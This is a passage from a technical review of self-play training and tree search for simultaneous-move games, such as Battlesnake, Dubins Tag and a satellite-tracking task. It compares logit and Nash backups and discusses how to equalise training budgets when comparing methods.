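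### What the experiments found

The December version's experiments measured exploitability in two games. In Dubins Tag, an attacker tries to reach a circular goal before a defender intercepts it. Both move like cars, which can steer but not turn on the spot. In the satellite task, an observer in low Earth orbit tries to keep a manoeuvring target in view while the target tries to escape. The observer can lose the target in the Earth's shadow and should avoid looking straight at the Sun. The target learned to drop to a lower orbit, where it moves faster, and to take advantage of moments when something blocked the observer's view.

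Becker and Sunberg fixed one player's policy and computed how well the best possible opponent would do against it. In Dubins Tag, the raw network's defender became steadily harder to exploit during training, while its attacker stayed about the same. In the satellite task, the network's guaranteed payoff improved over training. Adding search to the finished network reduced exploitability further in both games, and more simulations reduced it more. These curves compare the method only with other versions of itself, not with other algorithms.

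The revised version tests regret transfer separately, using 32 paired trials on one game with five decisions to compare searches with and without a warm start after 64 updates. A warm start with the exact regrets and strategies cut the gap to equilibrium by about 40%, from 0.251 to 0.150. The gain shrank when the transferred quantities had errors, and once the error reached 0.2, searches with the warm start did worse than those without it. These results are consistent with the bound, but they come from a single game.

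The matches gave every program 50 simulations per move, but not necessarily equal computing time. In Dubins Tag, most of the improvement came from the learned values. A search guided by them scored 0.60 more than an unguided search, and regret transfer added only about 0.05. Regret transfer clearly helped only in the satellite task, where it added 0.73 ± 0.30. Because these matches used single trained models, the ± 0.30 doesn't show how much the result would change if the same training ran again with a different random seed, and self-play runs can differ a lot.

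Yu's results also suggest that search was the main source of strength. A simple program that looked one turn ahead with a hand-written evaluation beat PokaiTrainer's policy networks in 71% of games when the networks played without search. With search, the network from the first round of self-play beat a separately trained policy network in 73% of games, even though the first round had only 1,000 self-play games and the separate policy had learned from 256,000. Self-play still mattered, because the network that had only imitated human games won 19.5% of games against the final network when both used the same search.

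Training then stalled after 32 rounds, and eight more rounds produced a network that won 50.8% against the previous one. The finished program won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets against human players on a public ladder. Self-play took about 250 hours of GPU time and training took 15. The whole process was run only once, as were the matches in the satellite task.

### Other ways to train or replace the network

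*Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games via Equilibrium Approximation* (Yu, Olshevsky and Chin, 2024; a different Yu) came before Simultaneous AlphaZero and trains a separate policy network for each player. Its method, NN-CCE, plays a batch of games and then works backwards from the last step. At each position it runs a variant of Exp3 for all players at once, with a network supplying the payoffs, and the result becomes the training target for the policy and for the value network one step earlier. The method needs a value network for every time step, so it is practical only for short games. Its regret guarantees cover the average of the players' strategies, but the published pseudocode returns the final weights, which are what the algorithm would play next. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report better results than existing multi-agent learning methods on card games, simulated football and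 StarCraft tasks.

Mahlau and colleagues adapted AlphaZero to simultaneous moves in 2024. Their system, Albatross, trains one network to model players of different strengths and another to respond to them, so in their comparison each network got half of AlphaZero's training time.

Exact solutions to smaller games can replace self-play as the guide for the search. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) studies teams of pursuers chasing evaders around a network of points. It uses Shapley's method to solve the games with one evader and either one or two pursuers exactly, then uses those solutions to guide a search of the full game. The search uses the small games' equilibrium strategies to propose joint moves, and their values in place of a value network.

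For instance, three pursuers and two evaders can split into a two-against-one chase and a one-against-one chase in six ways, and adding the exact values of the two chases gives an estimate for each split. The estimate misses any teamwork between the groups, so the search has to find it. The approach has no training loop that could fail, and Kumar and colleagues report that it clearly beat learned and hand-designed opponents. However, it needs a game that breaks up into pieces small enough to solve.

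## Can a shallow search of every joint move do better than sampling?

A search that samples joint moves leaves gaps in its tables. With two players and three moves each, there are 81 positions two steps ahead, so 50 simulations miss at least 31 of them. Fixed-depth search avoids this by expanding every joint move down to a set depth. Mahlau and colleagues used it in place of MCTS in AlphaZero's training loop and concluded it was the best adaptation to simultaneous moves, provided the search solves its matrix games in a particular way.

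### Every joint move to a fixed depth

For each decision, the program does the following:

1. It generates the position after every joint move, then every position after those, down to depth D.
2. The network estimates the value of each position at depth D. If the game has already ended there, the program uses the real result.
3. Positions with the same parent fill the table of one matrix game. The program solves it and gives the players' equilibrium payoffs to the parent as its value.
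4. It repeats step 3 one level up, until it has solved the matrix game at the root.

The search applies Shapley's equation down to depth D and uses the network's value estimates for the positions there. The equilibrium strategies and values at the root become the training targets. During self-play, Mahlau and colleagues' program draws half of its moves from the root strategy and half by Boltzmann exploration, a softmax over the moves' estimated values.

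The search uses only the network's value output. The policy output learns from the search but doesn't guide it.

The number of positions to evaluate grows very quickly with depth:

| Depth | Two players, three moves each | Four players, three moves each | Goofspiel, 13 cards, known prize order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 leaves, 1 matrix game | 81 leaves, 1 matrix game | 169 leaves, 1 matrix game |
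| 2 | 81 leaves, 10 matrix games | 6,561 leaves, 82 matrix games | 24,336 leaves, 170 matrix games |
| 3 | 729 leaves, 91 matrix games | 531,441 leaves, 6,643 matrix games | 2,944,656 leaves, 24,506 matrix games |

Mahlau and colleagues' system searches to depth 3 with two snakes and depth 1 with four. A snake has three sensible moves, since turning back kills it, so the two-snake search has 729 leaves and 91 matrix games per decision. The number of leaves is close to the 800 network evaluations AlphaZero uses per move. The search can list all its leaves before evaluating any of them, so it can run the network on them in large batches, whereas MCTS needs the result of one simulation before it can choose the next.

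In the table, each joint move leads to a single next position. But in the Battlesnake modes where food appears at random, a program must average over many possible next positions or sample some of them.

By Becker and Sunberg's γ^D bound, a complete search to depth 3 reduces the network's worst error by only 3% at the discount of 0.99 that Mahlau and colleagues use. The practical gain probably comes from step 2, because a trapped snake often dies within three moves and the search then uses the real result instead of an estimate.

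### The same idea without a network

Bošanský and colleagues had already compared a shallow exact search with sampling, using hand-written evaluation functions. Their solver used iterative deepening, searching to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on until its one second ran out.

To save time, it used the double-oracle method, which starts each matrix game with only one move per player. The method solves this small game, finds each player's best reply from the full list of moves, adds those replies to the table and solves again. When neither player has a better reply to add, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game, often with only part of the table filled in.

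These are the percentages of matches that the solver won:

| Game | Against decoupled UCT | Against regret matching | Against SM-OOS | Against Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, only the solver has an evaluation function | 36.0 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| Tron, only the solver has one | 53.8 | 65.0 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Tron, both have one | 42.7 | 46.3 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Oshi-Zumo, only the solver has one | 77.6 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
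| Oshi-Zumo, both have one | 11.8 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 52.9 |

The solver had a poor evaluation function in Goofspiel and lost to programs that had none. In Tron and Oshi-Zumo its evaluation functions were good, and it beat every sampling rule that lacked one. With the same functions, decoupled UCT overtook the solver in both games, and regret matching overtook it in Tron.

More time helped the sampling rules more than the solver. Five seconds instead of one gave the sampling rules five times as many simulations, but wasn't enough for the solver to complete another level.

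The rows in which both sides have an evaluation function are closest to AlphaZero's situation. On this evidence, a shallow search that solves its matrix games exactly has no general advantage over sampling. During training, though, the network also has to learn from the strategies that the search produces.

### Near ties

Suppose the network values a player's two moves at 0.50 and 0.49, whatever the opponent does. The Nash strategy plays the first move every time. If the next round of training changes the values to 0.49 and 0.50, the Nash strategy plays the second move every time. An error of 0.01, which is tiny for a neural network, has reversed the policy target.

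The value target, by comparison, is 0.50 both times.

Nash strategies don't always jump like this. In the small game from the earlier sections, raising the payoff for A against A from 2 to 2.1 lowers the row player's probability of playing A only from 0.4 to about 0.392. They jump when two moves are almost equally good and the opponent has no reason to keep the player indifferent between them.

An exact tie causes a similar problem, because every mixture of the tied moves is then an equilibrium and the solver has to return one of them. Mahlau and colleagues' Nash solver goes through the sets of moves each player might use, starting with small sets, so it tends to return a single move when a mixture would do just as well. Which move it returns can depend on details unrelated to the game.

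### The logit equilibrium

In a logit equilibrium, each player favours better moves smoothly. Every move gets a probability proportional to

exp(τ × the move's average payoff against the other players' strategies)

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 0 all moves are equally likely, and as τ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best one. (Many other fields use "temperature" for the inverse of this number.) The strategies form an equilibrium when this holds for all players at once. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the broader family, quantal response equilibria, in 1995 to describe people who make mistakes, and more often when the mistakes are cheap.

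Players also arrive at exactly these probabilities if each maximises their average payoff plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is 1/τ times the entropy of their strategy, which measures how spread out the strategy is.

In the small game, let p be the row player's probability of A and q the column player's. Playing A instead of B earns the row player 5q − 2 more and the column player 2 − 5p more. The two conditions are

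p = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(5q − 2))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(2 − 5p)))

Solving them together gives:

| Temperature | Row player's probability of A | Column player's probability of A | Value to the row player | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.196 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.200 | 0.03 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0 |

At temperature 1 the column player happens to be near 0.4 already. Against that strategy, the row player earns about 0.17 from A and 0.22 from B. Because these payoffs are so close, the row player chooses A and B almost equally often, which is a serious mistake against a column player who notices. At temperature 10 both players are close to the equilibrium.

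In the near tie, with a temperature of 10, the change in values lowers the first move's probability from about 52.5% to 47.5%, whereas the Nash strategy would have lowered it from 100% to 0%.

The drawback of this stability is that a logit player keeps making small mistakes. At temperature 10, if one of two moves is worse by 0.1, the player still chooses it 27% of the time. If it is worse by 0.5, the probability drops to 0.7%. A player with K moves can lose at most ln(K)/τ by playing this way. For three moves at temperature 10, that limit is 0.11, which is noticeable in a game with payoffs from −1 to 1.

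In a two-player zero-sum game, the value of each matrix game can also be off by up to 0.11, so after three levels the error at the root could reach about 0.33. The real error is probably usually much smaller, since the small game's value at temperature 10 is within 0.001 of the correct one.

### Finding it by stochastic fictitious play

Mahlau and colleagues compute the logit equilibrium by stochastic fictitious play. Both players start with equal probabilities for all moves. In each iteration, each player computes the softmax reply to the other's current strategy and shifts their own strategy part of the way towards it.

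If both players in the small game at temperature 1 move all the way to the softmax reply each time, the row player's probability of A goes 0.50, 0.62, 0.47, 0.32, 0.51, 0.73, and the swings keep widening. Smaller steps damp the swings. The method converges if the step sizes shrink to zero but add up to infinity, so that the players can still move any distance.

Mahlau and colleagues compared four step-size schedules on 100,000 randomly generated matrix games with six moves per player and temperatures between 0 and 10. The best one takes one step of size 1, two of size 1/2, three of size 1/3, and so on. In the small game at temperature 1, it brings the players to 0.45 and 0.40 after six steps, and they eventually converge to 0.49 and 0.39.

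Their searches run 150 iterations on every matrix game, or 13,650 per decision at depth 3. After 150 iterations the step size is 1/17, which is small enough when one move is clearly best, but not always when the players have to mix. In the small game at temperature 10, a step of size α multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about √((1 − α)² + (12α)²), so the players get closer only if α is below about 1/72. The schedule takes more than 2,600 iterations to reach that step size. At a step size near 1/17, each player's probability of A keeps swinging between roughly 0.3 and 0.5.

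The value is less affected, because its error is five times the product of the two players' errors, or only 0.05 if both are off by 0.1. But the policy targets in such positions would be noisier than the exact logit equilibrium. Battlesnake's payoffs cover a narrower range than the small game's, so its swings should be smaller.

### A test on one Battlesnake position

To test whether Nash strategies change abruptly during training, Mahlau and colleagues trained AlphaZero with decoupled UCT for 15 hours on a 5 × 5 Battlesnake board, using one graphics card and 15 processor cores. They saved the network at regular intervals. After training, they took one position where moving up and moving right are equally good for one of the snakes. For each saved network, they built the matrix game from its values and solved it for both the Nash equilibrium and the logit equilibrium, with a temperature of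 5 for the latter.

The probability of moving up under the Nash equilibrium oscillated between 0 and 1 during training, while the probability under the logit equilibrium changed much less. Mahlau and colleagues take this as a sign that logit equilibria are better training targets.

This is only one position, chosen because it has a tie, so it doesn't show how often the problem comes up. Temperature 5 also makes the result look smoother than it would at the main comparison's temperature of 10, where the probabilities react about twice as strongly to the same change in values. Even a steady target could be wrong.

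### Six searches inside AlphaZero

The main comparison covers AlphaZero trained with six different searches. Four are sampling searches that use the selection rules compared earlier (decoupled UCT, Exp3, regret matching and SM-OOS). The other two search to a fixed depth and solve every matrix game, one for a Nash equilibrium and the other for a logit equilibrium at temperature 10.

They played three modes of Battlesnake. In all of them, a snake dies if it hits a wall or a snake's body, and when two heads collide the longer snake survives. The first mode is Tron, which has two snakes, no food and bodies that grow every turn, so a game on a 7 × 7 board lasts at most 24 steps. The other two modes, one with two snakes and one with four, are stochastic because food appears on random squares. Snakes that don't eat starve.

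With two snakes, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. With four, the survivors share +1 each time another snake dies.

Mahlau and colleagues did five training runs for each search in each mode, using different random seeds. Each run lasted one day in Tron and two days in the stochastic modes, and they compared the searches by hours of training. They dropped the two worst searches before the stochastic modes to save computation. In total, there were 70 runs and 110 days of training.

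The trained agents then played against a search program without a neural network. It uses decoupled UCT with 2,000 iterations per move and judges positions by area control, which counts the squares each snake can reach before any other snake. In the stochastic modes it also considers how close each snake is to starving.

| Mode | Training per run | Searches compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tron, two snakes | One day | All six | Regret matching and SM-OOS best; Exp3 and the Nash backup worst |
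| Stochastic, two snakes | Two days | The other four | Logit backup best by a large margin |
| Stochastic, four snakes | Two days | The other four | Logit backup best, with decoupled UCT close behind |

Mahlau and colleagues published these results as a chart of means and standard deviations, without a table of numbers.

Their explanation is that MCTS works well in chess because it searches deeply along a few promising lines, and that this advantage disappears when players move at once because the best move depends heavily on what the others do. That is plausible, but it should also apply to Tron, where two sampling rules did better. Tron games are short and involve no chance, so simulations may reach actual game outcomes more often there.

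The Tron ranking matches the older results of Bošanský and colleagues, where regret matching and SM-OOS were also the two strongest sampling rules when every program had an evaluation function. The match is more convincing because the two studies used different boards and the older one had no training. In both studies, a shallow Nash search was no better than good sampling in Tron.

The large margin in the two-snake stochastic mode is the strongest evidence for the logit backup. The narrow lead with four snakes could easily be chance, because there were only five runs per search. The theory is also weaker with four snakes, since a game with more than two players can have several logit equilibria and the solver may find any of them.

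### Why the logit backup won is still unclear

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of searching every joint move from the effect of the softmax. Fixed-depth search with Nash equilibria was one of the two worst searches in Tron, so searching every joint move isn't enough by itself. But Mahlau and colleagues didn't run the Nash backup in the stochastic modes, where the logit backup won. They also didn't try an MCTS that keeps a table of joint moves at each node and solves it for a logit equilibrium. If that had done as well, the softmax would explain the result, not the full-width tree.

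The sampling rules may also have had a worse starting point. As Mahlau and colleagues describe them, only decoupled UCT uses the network's policy to guide its search, while regret matching, Exp3 and SM-OOS start every new node from scratch. Learned regrets, as in Simultaneous AlphaZero, are one way to fix this. Mahlau and colleagues also don't list the sampling rules' exploration settings or number of simulations. Bošanský and colleagues found that the best exploration rate for Exp3 was 0.1 in one game and 0.8 in another, so a poorly chosen rate could explain a last place.

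Another problem is that all the agents faced the same opponent. A logit equilibrium assumes that players make mistakes, and this opponent does, so the logit backup may have suited that opponent. A search that trains a safer player could score lower against such an opponent.

Measuring exploitability would have settled this, at least on a small board. Mahlau and colleagues solved a 5 × 5 board without random food exactly, which gave them the true logit equilibrium at every temperature. But they used this solution to check how accurately a network had learned the equilibrium, not to compare the six searches.

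Mahlau and colleagues' own system, Albatross, uses search in training but plays matches straight from its policy network. If the agents in the comparison did the same, the results show which search produces the best training targets, and a different search could still be best for picking moves during a match.

Finally, all three modes come from one family of games, in which each player has about three sensible moves. At the first bid of Goofspiel, even a depth-2 search needs 30 times as many network evaluations as AlphaZero uses, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to games like Goofspiel.

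No one seems to have repeated the comparison. Becker and Sunberg's matches didn't include decoupled UCT, fixed-depth search or a logit backup. Yu's Pokémon experiment with decoupled UCT didn't change the search used in training.

A replication could use *Albatross*, which ymahlau published on GitHub. It contains code for MCTS, SM-OOS and fixed-depth search, solvers for both kinds of equilibrium, trained AlphaZero models, and scripts for generating training configurations and running tournaments. Its documentation doesn't give the numbers behind the chart.

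## What makes a training budget equal?

Mahlau and colleagues gave each of their six searches the same number of hours on the same hardware. Two systems that train for equal hours can still differ by a factor of ten in how many positions they learn from or how often they run their networks, so another search might have won under a different definition of "equal".

### Five units

Researchers can hold any of these equal:

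- **Hours on the same hardware.** Hours include every cost, but they also reward well-written code and machines that happen to suit one method.
- **Game steps.** These are the moves the programs actually play during self-play. The count ignores all the work inside the search.
- **Simulator calls.** A call is one use of the rules to work out a next position, whether in the game or inside the search. This unit matters most when the simulator is slow.
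- **Network evaluations.** This is how often the program runs the network on a position. It is often the main cost on a graphics card, but it leaves out work on ordinary processors.
- **Training positions.** This is the number of examples the network learns from. The count ignores what each example cost to produce.

Here is what one decision costs in a game with two players and three moves each:

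| Method | Simulator calls | Network evaluations | Training positions per million evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth search, depth 3 | 819 | 729 | about 1,400 |
| 50 simulations, one evaluation each | 50 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 50 simulations, evaluating every next position | up to 450 | up to 450 | at least 2,200 |
| No search | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

With the same number of network evaluations, a 50-simulation search produces about 15 training positions for every one from fixed-depth search. That assumes each simulation runs the network once, as in AlphaZero. In Simultaneous AlphaZero, Becker and Sunberg run the network on all nine possible next positions whenever they add a position to the tree, which reduces the ratio to about 1.6 to 1. Fifty simulations can therefore require very different amounts of computation in different systems.

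Counting network evaluations also leaves out the computation needed to solve matrix games, which takes 13,650 solver iterations per decision in Mahlau and colleagues' depth-3 search. They paired each graphics card with 14 processor cores to keep their cluster fully busy. With fewer cores, fixed-depth search might have produced fewer positions per hour with the same number of network evaluations per position.

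Tree search has overheads too. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for its programs in Go on a 9 × 9 board. Choosing a move took about 0.7 milliseconds without search and 1.39 seconds with 800 simulations, or about 1.7 milliseconds per simulation. A simulation therefore took more than twice as long as a plain run of the network.

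### The same runs, two rankings

Ota and colleagues also trained AlphaZero in 9 × 9 Go with different numbers of simulations per move. They measured the budget in simulator calls, including those made during search, and tested each network against a fixed pretrained opponent, with neither side using search.

Dividing the calls by the simulations per move gives the approximate number of training positions, so the same results can also be compared at equal positions. These are the win rates in percent:

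| Simulations per move | After 800 million simulator calls | After 100 million training positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 61 | 35 |
| 8 | 69 | 69 |
| 16 | 57 | 80 |
| 32 | 34 | 78 |

AlphaZero with 4 simulations beats AlphaZero with 32 by a wide margin when both get the same number of simulator calls, but loses when both get the same number of training positions. More simulations give better training targets, but each target takes more simulator calls.

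The size of the budget also matters. With 800 million calls, 8 simulations per move worked best, but with 4.8 billion, 16 did. AlphaZero with 64 simulations rose from 15% to 72% with the larger budget. A comparison at a single budget can't show which method would win with more training.

### Training without search

Ota and colleagues ran these tests to check a method of their own, KLENT, which does no search during training. Its network outputs a policy π and a value Q for each move, and the program then plays from an improved policy proportional to

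exp((Q + β log π) / (α + β))

The β term keeps the new policy close to the old one, and α keeps it from becoming too predictable. The network then trains to copy the improved policy. Every simulator call produces a training position.

KLENT won 89% of its games against the fixed opponent after 800 million calls. AlphaZero needed 3.2 to 4 billion calls to reach 88% or 89%, even with its best number of simulations. On average across five board games, KLENT reached a 50% win rate after 75 million calls, while Gumbel AlphaZero needed 300 million.

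The reported advantage is less than fourfold when measured in hours. Ota and colleagues say that KLENT cut the time needed to overtake the fixed opponent in 9 × 9 Go by more than 25%.

A rough calculation shows why the two figures can differ so much. Suppose each position trains the network once, and training on a position takes as much computation as three network evaluations. KLENT's 800 million calls, at one per position, require the equivalent of 0.8 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.2 billion evaluations. AlphaZero's 4 billion calls, at 16 simulations per move, produce 250 million positions and require 4 + 3 × 0.25 = 4.75 billion. KLENT makes 80% fewer calls but uses only about a third less network computation. If each position trained the network twice, the difference in computation would nearly disappear.

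The result also depended on how many simulations per move AlphaZero used. The main comparison used 32, which gave AlphaZero 34% after 800 million calls in 9 × 9 Go, 55 points behind KLENT. With 8 simulations, KLENT's lead would have been 20 points, so most of the original gap came from a poor setting for AlphaZero. The published sweep covers AlphaZero but not Gumbel AlphaZero, the stronger competitor.

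### Equal training positions

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* compares AlphaZero with approximate value iteration (AVI), a simpler method that learns only a value function, using the same number of training positions for each. At each position, AVI evaluates the result of every legal move and uses the best value as the training target. It usually plays the move with that value, and otherwise plays a random one.

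Both methods used the same game code and network body, and trained on the same number of positions with the same batch size and number of updates. The researchers reported computation separately, as the number of forward runs of the network plus three times the number of backward runs (the ones that adjust its weights).

In Connect Four, a position has at most seven legal moves and is used about four times to train the network. By this measure, AVI uses at most 7 + 3 × 4 = 19 units per position. With 512 simulations per move, AlphaZero uses 512 + 12 = 524 units, about 28 times as much. Training took roughly two hours for AVI and two days for AlphaZero, a factor of 24. The researchers used several kinds of machine, so they treat these times only as a guide.

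AVI learned more accurate values than AlphaZero at every search size tested, in both Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so the researchers could measure the errors exactly. AlphaZero with 512 simulations used far more computation and still learned worse values, so extra computation can't explain AVI's lead.

The matches are harder to interpret. With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, AVI averaged +0.38 in Hex and −0.09 in Connect Four against AlphaZero with 512 simulations. AVI lost narrowly in Connect Four, but AlphaZero used about 28 times as much training computation and evaluated 512 positions per move to AVI's seven. Giving both methods the same number of training positions therefore reveals little about which makes better use of computation in that game.

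When training budgets are equal in one unit, a result is most convincing if the winner had the smaller budget in the other units. Otherwise, the claim should include the unit in which the budgets were equal.

In a simultaneous-move game, AVI would become a fixed-depth search of depth 1. With three moves per player, it would evaluate nine positions and solve one matrix game per decision, using about an eightieth as many network evaluations as a depth-3 search. Mahlau and colleagues searched to depth 3 with two snakes, so their comparison doesn't show whether the extra depth was worth the computation. AVI's stability might not carry over to simultaneous moves. The researchers suspect that it depends on players taking turns, because the viewpoint flips at every move and errors may cancel.

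### Two networks on half the time each

An equal budget was harder to set when Mahlau and colleagues compared AlphaZero with Albatross, which trains a second network to respond to its first. They gave both systems the same total training time and hardware, so each of Albatross's networks trained for half as long as AlphaZero's.

This is a sensible way to keep a system from winning just because it trains two networks. It also counts all of Albatross's training toward its budget, including that of the first network, which exists mainly to train the second. Both systems use fixed-depth search with a logit backup, so differences in search code quality are unlikely to explain the result.

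An hour doesn't provide the same training in AlphaZero and Albatross. In the published pseudocode, AlphaZero stores an example from every player's viewpoint at each step, while Albatross's response network learns only from the viewpoint of the player it controls. With two players, that is half as many examples per step. However, the response network's search takes less processor time, because it gets the opponent's strategy from Albatross's first network and computes one softmax instead of running 150 iterations on every matrix game. Mahlau and colleagues don't report how many positions each network trained on.

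Equal training hours also don't show whether either system had finished learning. If AlphaZero had stopped improving halfway through, the remaining hours added nothing, and Albatross lost nothing by splitting its hours between two networks. If AlphaZero was still improving quickly, the split may have made Albatross much weaker. Testing AlphaZero after half the hours and after twice the hours would help distinguish these cases.

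Neither budget includes tuning. Mahlau and colleagues chose AlphaZero's search by its results against the same kind of program they used as the opponent in the main matches. This probably helped AlphaZero, although Albatross uses that search too. They also tested how to distribute the temperatures that Albatross trains on, a step AlphaZero doesn't need.

Computation during matches is a separate question. Albatross doesn't search then, and Mahlau and colleagues don't say whether AlphaZero did.

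The hours themselves are also unclear. The description of the search comparison gives one set of training times for AlphaZero, and the list of settings for the Battlesnake experiments gives another:

| Mode | Hours in the search comparison | Hours in the list of settings | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tron, two snakes | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Stochastic, two snakes | 48 | 96 | 3 |
| Stochastic, four snakes | 48 | 48 | 2 |

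The two sources disagree only for the stochastic mode with two snakes. Mahlau and colleagues may have trained both systems for longer in the main matches, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. They may also have reused the 48-hour AlphaZero networks against an Albatross trained for 96 hours, which would have given Albatross twice the budget in that mode. This is the least likely explanation because they state that the two systems had equal time, but the published hours don't rule it out.

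### Training budget and search budget

Equal training doesn't imply equal search during a match, or vice versa. In Becker and Sunberg's matches at 50 simulations per move, one program was an unguided search with no learned network, so it had no training budget.

Its losses show that training helps a 50-simulation search, but not that Simultaneous AlphaZero's training method is better than another way of using the same hours.

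A guided search can also run its network up to 450 times per move, while the unguided search doesn't use a network. Giving the unguided search more simulations until it plays as well as the guided one would be more informative, because the number it needs would show how much search the training replaces.

The search budget used in evaluation can also change the size of the gap between two methods. In 9 × 9 Go, the AlphaZero network that Ota and colleagues trained with 32 simulations won 34% of its games against the fixed opponent when neither side searched, and 7% when both sides used 800 simulations per move. KLENT won 89% in both conditions. In full-size Go, KLENT and AlphaZero learned at about the same rate when measured without search, but KLENT won every game when their final networks played each other with 800 simulations per move.

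Another way to separate training from search is to keep the search fixed and replace only part of the network. In Othello and 9 × 9 Go, the AVI researchers used MiniZero, a publicly available AlphaZero-type program. AVI lost to it when it looked only one move ahead and MiniZero used 200 simulations. But MiniZero became stronger in both games when its search used AVI's value estimates in place of its own. The learned values were good, and the weakness was in how AVI chose its moves. (Such a hybrid has to run two networks, so it is useful as a test and not as a player.)

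### Tuning and baselines

Equal training budgets don't make a comparison fair if one method has carefully chosen settings and the other has defaults. The AVI study tested three exploration rates for AVI and three exploration constants for AlphaZero. For both methods, the largest value tested worked best, so either might have improved with a wider range.

Ota and colleagues tested 27 combinations of settings for KLENT in 9 × 9 Go, with three runs of each. For PPO and DQN, two standard learning methods that don't search, they based the settings on a popular software library. KLENT learned faster than both on average, but that doesn't show how well PPO or DQN would do with as much tuning.

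Baselines without search are especially important for simultaneous-move games, where searching every joint move takes a lot of computation. Becker and Sunberg name PPO as a popular search-free method, citing *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* by Rudolph and colleagues (2026), but include no PPO player in their matches. Mahlau and colleagues compared Albatross with PPO only in a cooperative cooking game. Neither study shows whether searching during training beats a well-tuned method without search when the players compete.

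A baseline from a turn-based game would probably need new settings. In a zero-sum matrix game, Ota and colleagues prove that KLENT's update settles down if it starts close enough to its limit and

α(α + 2β) > ‖R‖² / 4

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the payoff table. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, the right-hand side is 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 1 the left-hand side is 1.25, and in their experiments the strategies converged. With α = 0.3 it is 0.69, and the strategies kept cycling. The settings that worked in all five board games were α = 0.03 and β = 0.1, which give about 0.007. A researcher who copied them into Battlesnake could easily end up with a weak baseline and wrongly conclude that search is essential.

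The rule for choosing moves in the test also needs to change. Ota and colleagues had the trained networks always play their most probable move, which is fine in Go. In a simultaneous-move game, always playing the most probable move would discard the mixed strategy the network learned.

### Seeds and seats

Because self-play runs can differ a lot, one run per method isn't enough. A 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side with three runs, 1.2 with five, and 0.5 with twenty. Ota and colleagues used three runs, Mahlau and colleagues used five, and the AVI researchers used twenty for AVI and five for AlphaZero. Becker and Sunberg played 1,000 games for each pairing but trained each system only once.

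Players should also swap seats, since many games favour one side. The AVI researchers played every opening from both sides. Becker and Sunberg averaged each program's advantage over the two seats, which is fair but can hide what happened. These are the observer's average scores in the satellite task, where the target wants the score to be low:

| Observer's search | Unguided target | Target with learned values | Target with learned values and regrets |
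|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 14.63 | 8.47 | 8.41 |
| Learned values | 11.42 | 7.29 | 7.37 |
| Learned values and regrets | 13.97 | 8.82 | 9.36 |

Averaged over the seats, the search with learned values beat the unguided search by (11.42 − 8.47) / 2 ≈ 1.48. All of that advantage came from playing the target, so training clearly helped the target hide. As the observer, the search with learned values scored lower than the unguided search against every target. Adding learned regrets brought the observer back to roughly the unguided level, so there is little sign that training helped it follow the target.

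### Opponents and exploitability

A win rate against one opponent measures how well a program plays against that opponent. Elo ratings combine results against many opponents, but they depend on which players are in the pool. Ota and colleagues found that changing the pool could considerably shift the ratings of unchanged programs, and they warn against comparing Elo ratings between papers.

Simultaneous-move games make this worse, because wins can form a cycle. Suppose three programs always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, so they all get the same rating. Adding a second scissors program raises rock's rating and lowers paper's, although neither program has changed.

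Exploitability doesn't depend on the pool. Researchers can compute it exactly only in small enough games, such as Battlesnake on the 5 × 5 board that Mahlau and colleagues solved. In larger games, they can train an opponent specifically to beat the finished program, but this gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win by more.

In turn-based games, AVI has been evaluated by its value errors, the value lost through each wrong move, and its results against a perfect player. Value errors can be measured the same way in small simultaneous-move games, but the other two measures have to use the program's whole mixed strategy.

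### A protocol

A researcher comparing two training methods for a simultaneous-move game could do the following:

1. Choose the main budget unit before training starts, and record all five units for every run.
2. Give each method the same number of tuning runs, against opponents that won't appear in the final test. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, widen the range.
3. Include a tuned method without search and a fixed-depth search of depth 1 as baselines.
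4. Train each method at least five times with different seeds. Test the networks after half the budget, the full budget and twice the budget.
5. Play matches without search and at several search budgets, with equal time per move. Draw moves from each program's mixed strategy.
6. Swap seats and publish the results for each seat. Use several kinds of opponent, including at least one trained to exploit the finished program.
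7. On a small version of the game, compute exploitability for every trained network.
8. Check whether the winner also wins in the unit that suits the other method best. If not, name the unit whenever stating the result.

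## What if the opponent does not play the equilibrium?

In chess, a player doesn't need a model of the opponent to punish a blunder, because the best reply to the new position takes advantage of it. When both players move at once, a player has to choose a move before seeing the opponent's mistake.

In the small game, the row player wins 2 if both play A, wins 1 if both play B and loses 1 if the choices differ. If the column player always plays A, the row player could win 2 every time by playing A too. A row player who follows the equilibrium mixture, playing A 40% of the time, wins only 0.2 on average, the same as against a perfect opponent.

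Equilibrium play does gain from some mistakes. In the earlier example, where one row gives 3 or 4 and the other gives 2 or 0, the equilibrium row player always takes the better row, and a column player who picks the wrong column concedes 4 instead of 3. But a mistake helps the equilibrium player only if it is a bad response to the equilibrium strategy itself, and no column in the small game is a bad response.

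Becker and Sunberg aim for an equilibrium instead of guessing the opponent's strategy and planning against it. They call planning against a guess fragile because, in a zero-sum game, the planner loses whatever the opponent gains by departing from the guess.

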